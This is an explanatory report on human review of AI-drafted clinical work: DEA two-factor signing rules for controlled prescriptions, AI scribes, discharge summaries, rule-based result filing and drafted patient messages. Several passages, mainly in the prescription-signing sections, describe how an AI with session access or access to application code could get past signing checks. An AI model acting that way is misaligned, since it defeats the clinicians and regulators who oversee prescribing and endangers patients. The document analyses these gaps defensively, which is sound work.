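In many record systems, a doctor who is already logged in can activate a draft order with a click. Controlled drugs are an exception in the United States. These are medicines, such as opioids, stimulants and sedatives, whose supply the government restricts because people misuse them or become dependent on them. To send a prescription for one electronically, the prescriber must prove their identity again, in two different ways, when signing.

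The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices these drugs, introduced the rules in *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances* (2010). They are in Part 1311 of Title 21 of the federal regulations, and the government's online edition, eCFR, publishes them as *Electronic Prescriptions*. The rules specify how the software must work. A prescription is invalid if it comes from an application that does not meet the requirements, or if a doctor signs it while any required function is switched off.

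This section describes the rules in force on 7 August 2026. DEA (2025) amended Part 1311 in October 2025, but changed only the sections on how pharmacies and other registered buyers enrol to order stock from suppliers. In November 2026 the agency created a permanent route for prescribing controlled drugs by telemedicine without a prior in-person visit, with its own registration, record-keeping and monitoring requirements (Landi, 2026).

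### Who gets a credential, and who grants the right to use it

Suppose a surgeon is sending a patient home after repairing a broken wrist. An AI component reads the notes and drafts a prescription for twelve 5 mg tablets of oxycodone, an opioid. To sign the prescription, the surgeon needs a signing credential and permission to use it.

In a private practice, she gets the credential from an outside provider federally approved to check identities, or from an authority that issues digital certificates. The issuer must use two channels, such as email and post, so that a thief who controls her email account does not receive everything. A hospital may check her identity itself. Its credentialing office checks that she matches her government photo identification and that her state licence and DEA registration are current. It then authorises a separate department or an outside provider to issue the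 credential. The AI component would fail at this stage because it has no photo identification, licence or DEA registration.

The prescribing application must also restrict who can mark a controlled prescription as ready to sign and who can sign it. Changing those permissions takes at least two people. In a private practice, one designated person enters the change and a second, who must have a DEA registration, approves it with their own two-factor credential. In a hospital, two people approve the list of prescribers and send it to a separate department, where one person enters the permissions and another activates them. The practice or hospital must withdraw a prescriber's permission on the day it discovers that the prescriber has lost a token, let a registration expire or left the organization.

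Saltzer and Schroeder advised asking who can change a rule as well as whom it keeps out. There are few barriers in clinical software for which the answer is as definite as it is under Part 1311. With an ordinary permission, one administrator who ticks the wrong box could let an AI's account activate orders. Under Part 1311, a second person would have to confirm the change. An application that assigns rights by role must also refuse to give anyone the registrant role, which allows signing, without a link to a DEA registration number. These safeguards could still fail if the two people colluded or if the second approved whatever the first entered.

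### Where the software has to stop

The oxycodone prescription then goes through six steps, and the software has to wait for the surgeon at two of them.

| Step | Who or what may do it |
|---|---|
| Enter the drug, dose, quantity and directions | The surgeon, or an agent at her direction |
| Mark the prescription as ready for signing | The surgeon only |
| Complete the two-factor authentication | The surgeon only |
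| Add a digital signature and archive the record | The application, automatically |
| Send the prescription to the pharmacy | The application, as soon as possible |
| Change the prescription's required contents after signing | Nobody, because any change cancels it |

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) allows a secretary or agent, meaning someone who acts for the prescriber, to prepare a prescription for signature. DEA told practitioners in a 2019 presentation that signing "can not be delegated". The prescriber remains responsible if the prescription does not comply with the law, and the pharmacist has a corresponding liability. These provisions predate AI drafting and do not specify whether a program counts as an agent, but the answer would not change who is responsible for the signed prescription.

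The surgeon opens a list of controlled prescriptions for this one patient. For each, the screen must show:

- the date and the patient's full name
- the drug, its strength and form, the quantity and the directions
- any refills, or the earliest date on which the pharmacy may fill it, where these apply
- the prescriber's name, address and DEA registration number

She marks the oxycodone prescription as ready. If anyone changes one of these details afterwards, she has to review the prescription and mark it again. While the details are still on the screen, the application displays a statement that completing authentication legally signs the prescription and authorises the pharmacy to dispense the drug. It then asks her to authenticate.

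The prescriber must supply two of three factors: something she knows, such as a password; something she is, such as a fingerprint; and something she has, which must be a physical device separate from the computer she is signing in to. A program on that computer might find a saved password, but it cannot read the code on a key fob's display. If she uses a fingerprint, the reader must produce a false match in no more than one in a thousand comparisons.

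Only the signing step requires two-factor authentication. An AI that could operate the surgeon's screen during her open session might be able to mark the prescription as ready, although the rules reserve that step for her. She would then see a prompt for her fingerprint beside a prescription she had not yet considered. The application would have followed its usual sequence, but she would have made only one of the two decisions required of her.

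### Software makes the digital signature

A digital signature is a code that a program computes from a document with a secret key. If anyone changes the document, the code no longer matches. In the standard arrangement under Part 1311, the surgeon makes the legal signature by authenticating, which triggers the prescribing application to create the digital signature with its own key.

How easily an AI could issue a prescription by itself depends on its access to the prescribing application. A separate AI program that can only send drafts to the application cannot get past the authentication without the surgeon's credential. The barrier is weaker if the AI is part of the application or can change its code, because a bug that let the application skip the authentication could produce a signature that looked genuine. The pharmacy might not notice, because its software may only check a field in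 the message indicating that the prescriber signed, or show that field to the pharmacist.

The rules also allow a stronger method, in which the prescriber signs with a private key tied to her own digital certificate. If the signature is sent with the prescription, the pharmacy's software must verify it and check that the certificate is still valid. But the prescription may also be sent without the signature, in which case the pharmacy again relies on the field.

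The main protection against a faulty application is an outside audit or certification. This is required before anyone uses the application for controlled drugs, and again every two years or whenever the vendor changes a function related to the requirements. A vendor that adds AI drafting to its prescription screen would have to consider whether that counts as such a change. The case for a new audit is strong if the added component can access the signing code.

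### What the log can show

The application must record every time somebody creates, alters, marks as ready, signs, sends or deletes a controlled prescription, and every change to the signing permissions. Each entry gives the time, the type of event, whether it succeeded and, where applicable, who did it. The application must prevent changes to these entries and keep them for two years.

At least once a day, the application searches the log for warning signs, such as attempts at unauthorised access or interference with the log, or attempts by an online vendor's own staff to create or change prescriptions. One of the people who manage the permissions then decides whether each event compromised, or could have compromised, the prescription records. If so, that person must tell the vendor and DEA within one business day.

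The log for the oxycodone prescription can show that somebody signed it with the surgeon's credential, when they signed, and what it contained. The rules don't require the log to record that software wrote the draft, and the log cannot show that the surgeon read the prescription. Two seconds between marking and signing is too short to check much, but a longer interval is only weak evidence that she read it, because she may have been interrupted.

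Even if the surgeon reads everything on the signing screen, she might still sign a dangerous prescription. Suppose the patient already takes diazepam, a sedative that can dangerously slow breathing when combined with an opioid, and the AI missed it. Everything on the screen would be accurate, but the signing rules do not require the screen to show the patient's other medicines. The record system may warn her about the combination, but the rules do not require that either. They ensure that she sees what the pharmacy will receive, which helps against fraud and typing errors but helps less when the AI has chosen the wrong treatment.

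Shared credentials are even harder to detect. Part 1311 forbids prescribers to let anyone else use their token, password or other means of identification, and prescribers who fail to secure them can lose their DEA registration. But if the surgeon gives a colleague her token and password, the log records her name when the colleague signs. It would also record her name if she left the token connected and stored the password where an AI could use it. DEA therefore cannot use the logs to determine how common sharing is.

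The application must also send every prescriber a monthly list of the controlled prescriptions issued in their name, though the rules do not require the prescriber to read it. If the surgeon notices a prescription she did not sign, she has one business day to report it.

### Whether other orders should need the same signature

Whether a drug is controlled is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong order can do. Insulin and concentrated intravenous potassium are not controlled drugs, yet a wrong dose of either can kill within hours. Many controlled drugs are less dangerous in a single dose. The signing rules also don't cover every order for a controlled drug, because DEA's definition of a prescription excludes orders for drugs that a hospital inpatient will use immediately. The hospital's own barriers may therefore be the only ones that apply when an AI drafts a morphine order on a ward.

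These gaps are a reason to extend two-factor signing to other drugs. In the draft-order design, only a server rule stops the AI from activating an order. If the server also required proof that the doctor had authenticated, the AI would need the doctor's credential too. Much of the equipment already exists. *Comply with DEA regulations when ordering controlled substances*, from the software company Ontada, says that record systems need two-factor signing for certification. A doctor who already signs oxycodone orders with a token could use the same token to sign insulin orders.

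The argument against requiring signatures is that each one takes time. If authentication took ten seconds, a doctor who signed three controlled prescriptions a day would lose half a minute. If every kind of order needed a signature, a hundred orders would take nearly seventeen minutes to sign. These figures are illustrative, and the actual time depends on the equipment and how often it fails. A doctor who has left a token at home cannot sign, and at night the patient may have to wait for someone who can. Delaying the repeat potassium test described in the previous section could easily do more harm than an unwanted blood test.

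Frequent authentication may also become a reflex, like any other confirmation that clinicians repeat all day. Doctors might then be less attentive, even though their presence would be better documented.

Signing several orders together saves time but makes it easier to skip reading them. As a compromise, Part 1311 allows the surgeon to sign several prescriptions for one patient with a single authentication, provided she has marked each one as ready while its details were displayed. Ontada describes a signing prompt that appears when the doctor saves an order for one or more controlled drugs. The signing list covers one patient at a time, so a doctor cannot sign a day's prescriptions for twenty patients with one fingerprint. A hospital that wanted stricter signing requirements for insulin could copy this rule.

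Issuing the credentials also takes time, and how much depends heavily on the process. DEA's 2025 amendment gives figures for the separate system through which registered buyers order controlled drugs from suppliers. The agency estimated that a new application took three hours on paper, half of it spent on calls to DEA, and would take an hour and three quarters online. At the expected number of applications and renewals, the total would fall from about 187,000 hours a year to about 70,000. These figures don't measure the burden of signing prescriptions, but they show that bad administration can account for much of what people experience as the burden of security.

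Hospitals can adopt these rules separately. Requiring two people to widen an AI's permissions would guard against a serious configuration error without slowing any orders, because it takes extra time only when somebody changes the permissions. Cancelling an order whenever its contents change after signing would also add little burden in routine use. These two rules seem worth extending to most AI systems that prepare orders. The second authentication factor adds time to every order, so it makes more sense for a short list of drugs and procedures for which errors cause severe harm before anyone can correct them.

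### Bills that would let AI prescribe

This design does not prevent a legislature from changing who may prescribe. In 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* reported that neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine. Federal officials were working to change that and backed a pilot in Utah in which AI renews prescriptions, though not for controlled drugs.

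The main federal proposal is the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), which David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 7 January 2025. It would allow AI to count as a "practitioner" who can prescribe drugs under the federal food and drug law. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, the state concerned would have to authorise the AI system to prescribe, and the FDA would have to have approved, cleared or authorised the system.

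The bill doesn't specify which drugs an AI could prescribe, in what settings, or whether a physician would have to review the prescriptions, according to *A bill that could let AI prescribe drugs* (2025), on the website of the Office of Rep. David Schweikert. States and the FDA could therefore decide whether to require prior review. The same page reports that physicians considered the bill premature.

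The bill has made little progress. In late August 2026, Modern Action's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* still listed the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce as the latest action. An earlier version from Schweikert died in committee without discussion, according to HealthExec's *Healthcare AI newswatch*. The current bill will also lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

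Even if the bill passed, an AI could not sign the oxycodone prescription. DEA's rules rest on a different statute, the Controlled Substances Act, and the AI would still have no DEA registration. The two-factor requirement would be a weaker obstacle than it appears, because a program can store a password and an engineer could connect a security device to a separate machine that the program controls. The identity check and the registration tie the credential to a human being. If Congress or DEA allowed software to register, engineers could probably meet much of the technical standard for signing without a person.

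Some states are considering broader changes. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) describes a bill, HSB 766, that would license AI to diagnose, treat or prescribe without human supervision. House lawmakers advanced it in March 2026. The bill follows model legislation from the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank whose lobbyist argued that autonomous AI could fill gaps in underserved areas. A rule that only a doctor may sign does not help a patient who cannot get an appointment. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) compares licensed AI to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose professions also developed through supervised practice.

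The comparison works better for supervision than for accountability. A nurse practitioner who misuses a signing credential can lose the right to prescribe and much of their income. Suspending an AI's licence would have to deter the company behind it, so a licensing law would need to make that penalty large enough. In Iowa, Dennis Tibben of the Iowa Independent Physician Group objected that a trained human should remain as a safety check. A law can require a trained person to be present and take responsibility for the signature, as DEA's rules do, but it cannot make that person check the prescription carefully.

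Other proposals in Congress would not change prescribing rules. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes Senator Bill Cassidy's PATIENT AI Act, a discussion draft open for comment until 1 December 2026. The draft would divide oversight of health AI between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology. Under the Doctors Not AI Act, which four House members introduced in September 2026, insurers could use AI to process claims, but only a licensed clinician who had independently assessed the patient's case could refuse to cover a treatment as medically unnecessary.

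## Filing: notes, discharge summaries and test results

A surgeon has to prove her identity in two ways to sign an oxycodone prescription, but she can usually file the same patient's discharge summary with one click in a session that is already open, even though other doctors may base months of treatment on it. How easily an AI could file a document by itself therefore depends mostly on how its text reaches the medical record. A physician may copy the text in by hand, or the AI may place it in the record as a draft awaiting a signature. Some general practices in the UK also use software that files normal test results under a fixed rule, without a clinician opening each one.

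### Summaries that arrive by email

A discharge summary tells a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital and what still needs doing. April Liang, a hospital physician at Stanford, estimates that each one takes her 15 to 30 minutes, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). MedAgentBrief is a program that uses Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft the account of the patient's stay. Liang and her colleagues piloted it for ten weeks from August 2025 with the 11 physicians of a 24-bed unit and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026.

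*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, an earlier paper on the method, describes how the program builds a summary. The model writes a first draft from the admission note and the final progress note. It then goes through the remaining notes in date order, adds what seems important and tags each new statement with its source note. Finally, it checks for claims that the notes do not support, and the tags become links to the source notes. In the pilot, the program read only notes that physicians had signed, so it had no proper source for a test result that nobody had mentioned in a note.

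The program ran every night, and each morning the physicians received a secure email with a new draft for each of their patients. They could ignore the drafts. The program had no way to write to the record, so a physician who wanted to use a draft had to transfer the text to the discharge summary and sign it. A physician could still paste in a draft without reading it.

Over the ten weeks the program produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 219 of the final summaries, or 57 per cent. They also gave feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two. Asked what harm each draft could have done unedited, they answered "none" for 88. A conference abstract on the pilot, *MedAgentBrief*, breaks down the rest: 11 drafts with a potential for mild harm, which the physicians thought unlikely in nine cases, and one likely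 to cause moderate harm. (Stanford University's article gives 21 for mild harm, but the total would then be 110.)

The draft with the moderate rating reported that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and that the tablets were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A family doctor reading it could have mistaken the tablets for the rest of the original treatment. Two independent investigators later judged that the draft posed no risk.

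These numbers are encouraging for drafts that a physician will edit, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen without the physician. Of the 100 drafts with feedback, 88 came from the 219 discharges in which physicians had used the text, and 12 from the 165 in which they had not. If physicians rejected some drafts because the drafts were bad, the ratings largely omit those drafts. The abstract also notes that the sample was small, that it came from a single site, and that the unit's patients were less severely ill than many. Even if the 100 had been a random sample, finding no severe harm among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

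Omissions are the hardest errors to count. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the study's list of typical omissions, which were plans for stable chronic conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, and details that deserved more emphasis. The researchers add that physicians could identify these omissions during review, but the study learned of them from the physicians, so its data exclude any the physicians missed. Liang found the drafts most useful for patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before discharge, and one draft drew her attention to an anaemia that mattered for the patient's later care. Physicians who have just met a patient gain the most from a good draft, but they are also the least likely to notice when something is missing.

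The physicians overestimated the time they saved. According to TechTarget, more than 65 per cent thought the tool made them faster, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. Seven of them could be compared using the record system's logs. Five became faster, by at most 2.9 minutes per summary, and two became slower, by up to 1.5 minutes. The change was not statistically significant. Average burnout still fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, perhaps because correcting a draft feels like less work than writing one from scratch. But the pilot had no comparison group, and only ten physicians completed both surveys, two of whom reported more burnout.

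MedAgentBrief stayed in routine use for another six months. Stanford switched it off in April 2026 because the company that supplies its record system was about to introduce a similar tool. Moving such a tool into the record makes sense because a physician who copies text from an email can paste it into the wrong patient's chart, and a draft emailed at midnight does not reflect later changes in the patient's condition.

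### Drafts that wait inside the record

AI scribes are the most common tools for preparing notes. They record the conversation between clinician and patient and turn it into a draft note, which appears directly in the chart if the product is integrated. HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026) reports that a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions linked the use of AI scribes to modest savings in documentation time.

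Inside the record, a status distinguishes a draft from a final document. FHIR, for instance, can mark a document as preliminary or final, and only the signature should change it from preliminary to final. As with draft orders, the server has to stop the AI from changing the status or creating a document that is already final.

Two studies of discharge summaries suggest how useful it is to require a human signature. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) found that drafts from a language model embedded in the health record needed less editing than physicians' own accounts to approach a quality standard, but contained more invented statements. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital scored 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair a physician had written. The AI's summaries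 were shorter and less complete, and about equally correct. Both reviewers trusted 279 of the physicians' summaries and 249 of the AI's, and nine of the AI's were rejected outright. A hospital that filed the AI's summaries unread would have filed those nine, about one in 32. Human authorship is no guarantee either, since 13 of the physicians' summaries also failed to win both reviewers' trust.

Some products prepare changes to the patient's chart as well as text. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, an agent built into the record system of the American company Canvas Medical. Four of the nine authors, including the first two, list the company as their affiliation, so this is largely a developer's account of its own product. Hyperscribe transcribes the consultation in short segments, extracts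 instructions from the transcript, fills in the details of each instruction and converts it into a command, which is a structured change to the chart. The Diagnose command adds a condition to the patient's problem list, and the Prescribe command creates a medication order.

The agent can produce only the types of command on a predefined list, and the software checks each command against the patient's chart. This prevents whole categories of unexpected behaviour, in the spirit of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. But the list includes Prescribe, so a practice still has to establish whether each type of command takes effect only after someone signs it.

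Shah and colleagues had twenty clinicians write scoring criteria for 823 cases, most of them real consultations, and used them to compare seven versions of the agent. The median score rose from 84 to about 95 per cent. Early changes to the prompts and data formats made little difference, and most of the gain came when the company switched to newer language models. Even with the newer models, a quarter of the notes scored about 80 per cent or less. The researchers also report that 99.6 per cent of attempts to generate a note eventually succeeded, but success here means only that a note was completed, whether or not it was right.

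In feedback from practices, one clinician praised a note except that it attributed the psychiatric problems of the patient's father to the patient. The clinician who was in the room can catch that error, but a colleague who reads the filed note two years later has no reason to doubt such a plausible history. The developers rewrote the instructions on telling speakers apart and changed the transcription service, after which such complaints became rare. They listed "cross-patient data contamination", whose cause was unclear, as an example of a problem that needed longer investigation. Over three months the share of feedback entries reporting errors fell from 79 to 30 per cent, but there were only 107 entries, from early adopters, and the figures exclude errors that nobody reported.

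Hyperscribe can use each new segment of the conversation to revise entries from any earlier segment. This helps when a patient mentions something at the end that changes the meaning of what came before, but it also means that an entry a clinician checks halfway through may change later. The American rules on controlled drugs address this problem by requiring the prescriber to review a prescription again if its details change. A scribe could follow the same principle by accepting a signature only on the finished note.

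When a practice enables audit logging, Hyperscribe also records every prompt and response at each stage. Developers can use these records to find out whether an error arose in the transcript, the instruction or the command, but not whether the clinician read the note.

### What the NHS requires before a note enters the record

In England the requirement for human review comes mainly from guidance. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* asks organisations to make sure users review and approve any output before further action. NHS England's advice for staff, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, makes the clinician responsible for checking the notes every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review". Two clinical-safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, apply before anyone uses the product.

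| Source of the requirement | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 | The supplier | Manage clinical risks during development, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer |
| DCB0160 | The hospital or practice | Assess the risks of using the product locally, with a safety case and a hazard log |
| Guidance on scribing products | The hospital or practice | Ensure that users approve outputs before further action, train them and audit the notes |
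| Advice for staff | The clinician | Check every note and correct errors before it enters the record |

The standards cover risk management, while the rule that a person must approve each note comes from the guidance. Under DCB0160, a hospital would be expected to list the filing of an unread note as a hazard and say what prevents it. The safeguard could be a server that blocks unsigned notes or a training session for doctors, and these differ greatly in strength. The scribing guidance usefully suggests asking suppliers whether the user has manual control over the information written into other systems.

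NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states that health bodies must, for now, "have regard to" the standards, although changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow revised versions to become binding on health bodies and IT suppliers. NHS England's guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, is less exact and calls compliance legally required. The current versions date from 2018, and focus groups told NHS England that these lack requirements on governing AI. A consultation on revising them was due to close on 11 September 2026.

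NHS England favours integrating scribes with the record, because copying and pasting introduces errors and notes can end up in the wrong chart. This is a fair objection to designs like Stanford's email. But integration also removes the step in which a person copies the text into the record, so a strong signature requirement matters more.

Under the same advice, the organisation may delete the recording and the transcript once a clinician has approved the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but the recording is the only complete evidence of what the summary left out. If the organisation deletes every recording on approval, it can later prove that someone approved the note but cannot check whether the note was accurate. Keeping a small sample of recordings for audit would be a reasonable compromise.

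Review also affects whether a scribe counts as a medical device in Britain. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the MHRA, which regulates medicines and devices, gives examples. A product that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to check before saving is not a device, and neither is one that drafts a discharge summary for review. An agent that saves its notes without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them is a device. Because that example combines all three functions, it doesn't show how the MHRA would treat software that only filed unreviewed notes.

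Doctors' organisations have objected to the exemption. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that a summary already involves judgement, because the software selects what is important enough to include. The college also expects more of the responsibility for errors to fall on clinicians and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. The Royal College wants scribes to become part of agents that help physicians order the right tests, but it fears that light regulation now will lead to a failure and then to much tighter rules.

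On the same day as the ruling, NHS England's chief digital, data and technology officer and the MHRA's chief executive sent hospitals a letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). The two officials expect users to review, validate and approve a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for patient care. The advice to staff is slightly stricter, because it requires errors to be corrected before the text enters the record. The difference matters because colleagues will rely on a filed note without asking whether it has been reviewed yet.

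People who build these tools often want human review too. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed twenty people in the United States who develop, introduce or use healthcare AI, only a few of whom were practising clinicians. The head of one startup warned that putting AI-written histories straight into permanent records would lead to "terrible mistakes" if it happened often enough, and that some would severely affect patients' lives. His argument is that an error rate that looks harmless in one clinic adds up across millions of notes. A doctoral student working on clinical AI called current systems "0% autonomous". Another participant thought that checking outputs was probably a bigger bottleneck than producing them, which is the main practical argument for finding some documents that nobody needs to check.

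### Normal test results filed by rule

Normal test results are the obvious candidates. Most of the blood results that reach a general practice need no action. Suppose that 120 arrive in a day, that 90 of them are normal, and that each normal one takes 20 seconds. A doctor then spends half an hour a day confirming that nothing is wrong. (These figures are only illustrative.)

Filing software can take over that half hour with a rule that needs no language model. A cautious rule might file a result only if:

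- the test is on a list the practice has approved
- every value is within the laboratory's reference range
- the patient is not in an excluded group, such as people who are pregnant, taking a drug that needs monitoring or under follow-up for cancer
- the clinician who requested the test has not asked to see the result

Everything else goes to a clinician. Like the reflex orders described in the section on ordering, this kind of rule lets a person decide once for a whole class of cases. Doctors can read the rule before they agree to it, and the software will apply it the same way every time.

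Safety depends mostly on the exclusions, because a value within the laboratory's normal range can be abnormal for a particular patient. For example, a man whose prostate has been removed because of cancer should have almost no PSA, a protein made by the prostate, in his blood, so a value well within the normal range may mean that the cancer has come back. A fall in haemoglobin from 165 to 135 grams per litre in three months can point to internal bleeding, although both figures are normal for a man. Normal results can also need follow-up when a doctor ordered the tests to explain a symptom, such as weight loss, that remains unexplained.

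A strict rule, which files a panel of results only if every value is within its reference range, files less than one might expect. Laboratories usually set a reference range to include the middle 95 per cent of healthy people. If a panel contains ten values that vary independently, a healthy person has a 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent, chance of being in range on all ten. The other 40 per cent of healthy people's panels would go to a clinician. Real blood values are partly correlated, so the share would be somewhat lower, but a practice will still be tempted to allow small deviations. Each exception saves time but makes the rule harder to check.

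The rule can also fail without any error of medical judgement. A laboratory may change its units or codes, a patient's cancer diagnosis may be missing from the coded part of the chart, or a result may belong to someone else. If a practice deploys such software, these hazards belong in its safety case and hazard log under DCB0160.

### What happens to a result that leaves the list

Clinicians use the list of unopened results to see what they still need to review. If the software fails to file a normal result, the result stays on the list and a clinician spends 20 seconds on it. If the software files a result that needed action, the result leaves the list and nobody is prompted to look at it. The patient might call to ask, unless the practice has sent a message that the test was normal. A doctor who sees the value at the next appointment will probably assume that a colleague has already considered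 it.

Filing a result tends to remove the reason to follow up, which weakens an argument for automation in primary care. A professor of medicine told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that a moderate error rate might be tolerable there, but not in an emergency room, because follow-up lets doctors correct mistakes. That argument holds only for errors that leave a reason to follow up.

Requiring clinicians to file every result also carries risks. If they work through the list in order of arrival, a seriously abnormal kidney result may wait behind forty normal ones, and on a Friday afternoon it may wait until Monday. A doctor who has just confirmed eighty normal results may also confirm the next one without properly checking it. Many people select all the results that look normal and file them together. If there are ninety, the log records ninety decisions by the clinician instead of one, and the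 practice is in effect following an unwritten filing rule.

Sorting avoids part of this dilemma. If software moves abnormal results to the top of the list without filing anything, clinicians read those results sooner and still open any that it sorts wrongly. For urgent results, this provides most of the benefit of automatic filing, because the danger is delay. But it does not save the doctor the half hour. Whether saving that time justifies filing by rule depends on how often the rule is wrong, which a supplier's figure for hours saved does not measure.

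A practice could test an automatic filing rule by letting it run for some weeks without filing anything. Clinicians would file as usual, and the practice would look at every result that the rule would have filed but a clinician acted on. Once the rule was filing results, the practice could check a sample of them. The sample has to be large, because even if a doctor reviews 300 automatically filed results and finds none that needed action, up to 1 per cent of all those filed could still be wrong. If the rule files 90 results a day, that is nearly one error a day. Checking more of the riskier results, such as those that have changed a lot since the last test, would find errors faster than a random sample.

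Whatever the practice decides, the record should show who or what filed each result. With a one-line entry such as "Filed by rule, not seen by a clinician", the doctor at the next appointment would know that nobody has yet considered the result.

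## Replying: drafted messages that a clinician must send

AI-drafted replies, like long lists of normal test results, are easy to approve without much checking. For the replies, researchers have measured how often the check fails.

Nearly 90 per cent of American health systems let patients write to their care team through a portal, a secure website or app connected to the medical record. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) puts the rise in messages during the COVID-19 pandemic at 157 per cent, and the volume has stayed high since. Clinicians often answer after working hours, so a tool that drafts replies is appealing.

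### From the patient's message to the Send button

Suppose a woman messages her clinic that her calf has been swollen and painful since a long flight, which can be a sign of a blood clot. The record system passes her message to a language model. In an early version of Epic's tool, which Stanford piloted in 2023, one model first sorted each message as a general question or one about results, medications or paperwork. A second model, GPT-4, then drafted a reply using instructions for that category, the message, a few items from the chart such as the patient's age and allergies, and the last clinic note. If only an older note mentioned that the woman had had a clot before, GPT-4 would not receive that information.

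The clinician opens the message, sees the draft, and can choose "Start with Draft" to edit it or "Start Blank Reply" to write from scratch. Either way, no reply reaches the woman until the clinician sends it.

According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook for academic medical centres, some inbox tools can be set up to send replies themselves. As with draft orders, a hospital has to ask the vendor whether the server itself enforces the rule that a clinician must send each reply.

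Even if the barrier never fails, the woman gets a safe answer only if the clinician notices what is wrong with the draft.

### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues tested this in a simulation that they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts and edited the drafts as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four drafts contained a serious error, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

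- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. On average, a physician missed 66.6 per cent of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. (Medical Economics reports that five physicians caught the ketoacidosis. That would put the average at 67.5 per cent or more, a difference too small to matter here.)

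Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per error must have edited the draft but left in the part that could hurt the patient.

Afterwards, 95 per cent of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90 per cent trusted them and 75 per cent thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the correct drafts contributed to the missed errors, because people become less vigilant as a system proves more reliable. Physicians might therefore miss a larger share of the errors in a clinic where fewer than four drafts in 18 are wrong.

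There are also reasons to expect better results in practice. The patients were fictitious, so no physician knew them or faced consequences for a mistake. The study had no group that wrote replies from scratch, and a doctor who accepted "stomach bug" from a draft might have reached the same conclusion without it. With 20 physicians and four errors, the miss rate is a rough estimate, but it is still much too high for a safety case that relies on the physician to catch mistakes.

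### Drafts in real clinics

An earlier study at Mass General Brigham, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in April 2024, looked at what would happen if nobody edited the drafts. Six radiation oncologists assessed GPT-4's answers to 100 invented questions from cancer patients. They judged 82.1 per cent of the drafts safe and 58.3 per cent fit to send unedited, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham*. Hu and colleagues add that about 7 per cent carried a risk of severe harm or death.

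GPT-4 is long out of date and a newer model would probably do better on the same questions, but hospitals use whatever model their product contains. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (October 2026) compared Epic's drafts for 51 messages with those of two systems run by the institution. Clinicians rated the institution's drafts higher, mostly for completeness and empathy, with smaller differences in correctness, but still had occasional concerns about clinical recommendations.

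The first deployments found that clinicians ignored most drafts.

| Setting | Use of drafts | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 162 clinicians, 2023 | 20 per cent on average | No change in reading or writing time |
| UC San Diego, 52 physicians with access, published 2024 | Not given | Longer reading time, no change in reply time |
| New York, 75 health professionals, 2023–24 | 19.4 per cent | Turnaround 6.76 per cent faster |
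| Stanford, sample of 1,570 messages, 2024–25 | 132 drafts, or 8.4 per cent | Not measured |

Hu and colleagues summarise the first two. At Stanford, clinicians reported less mental load and exhaustion but saved no time. At San Diego, replies became longer, and in examples physicians kept the pleasantries but changed the substance. In another pilot, use of the drafts rose from 17.5 to 35.8 per cent in a follow-up phase that added nurses.

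The New York figures come from *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Better prompts raised use of the drafts there from 12 to 20 per cent. Physicians preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so one style will not suit a whole clinic.

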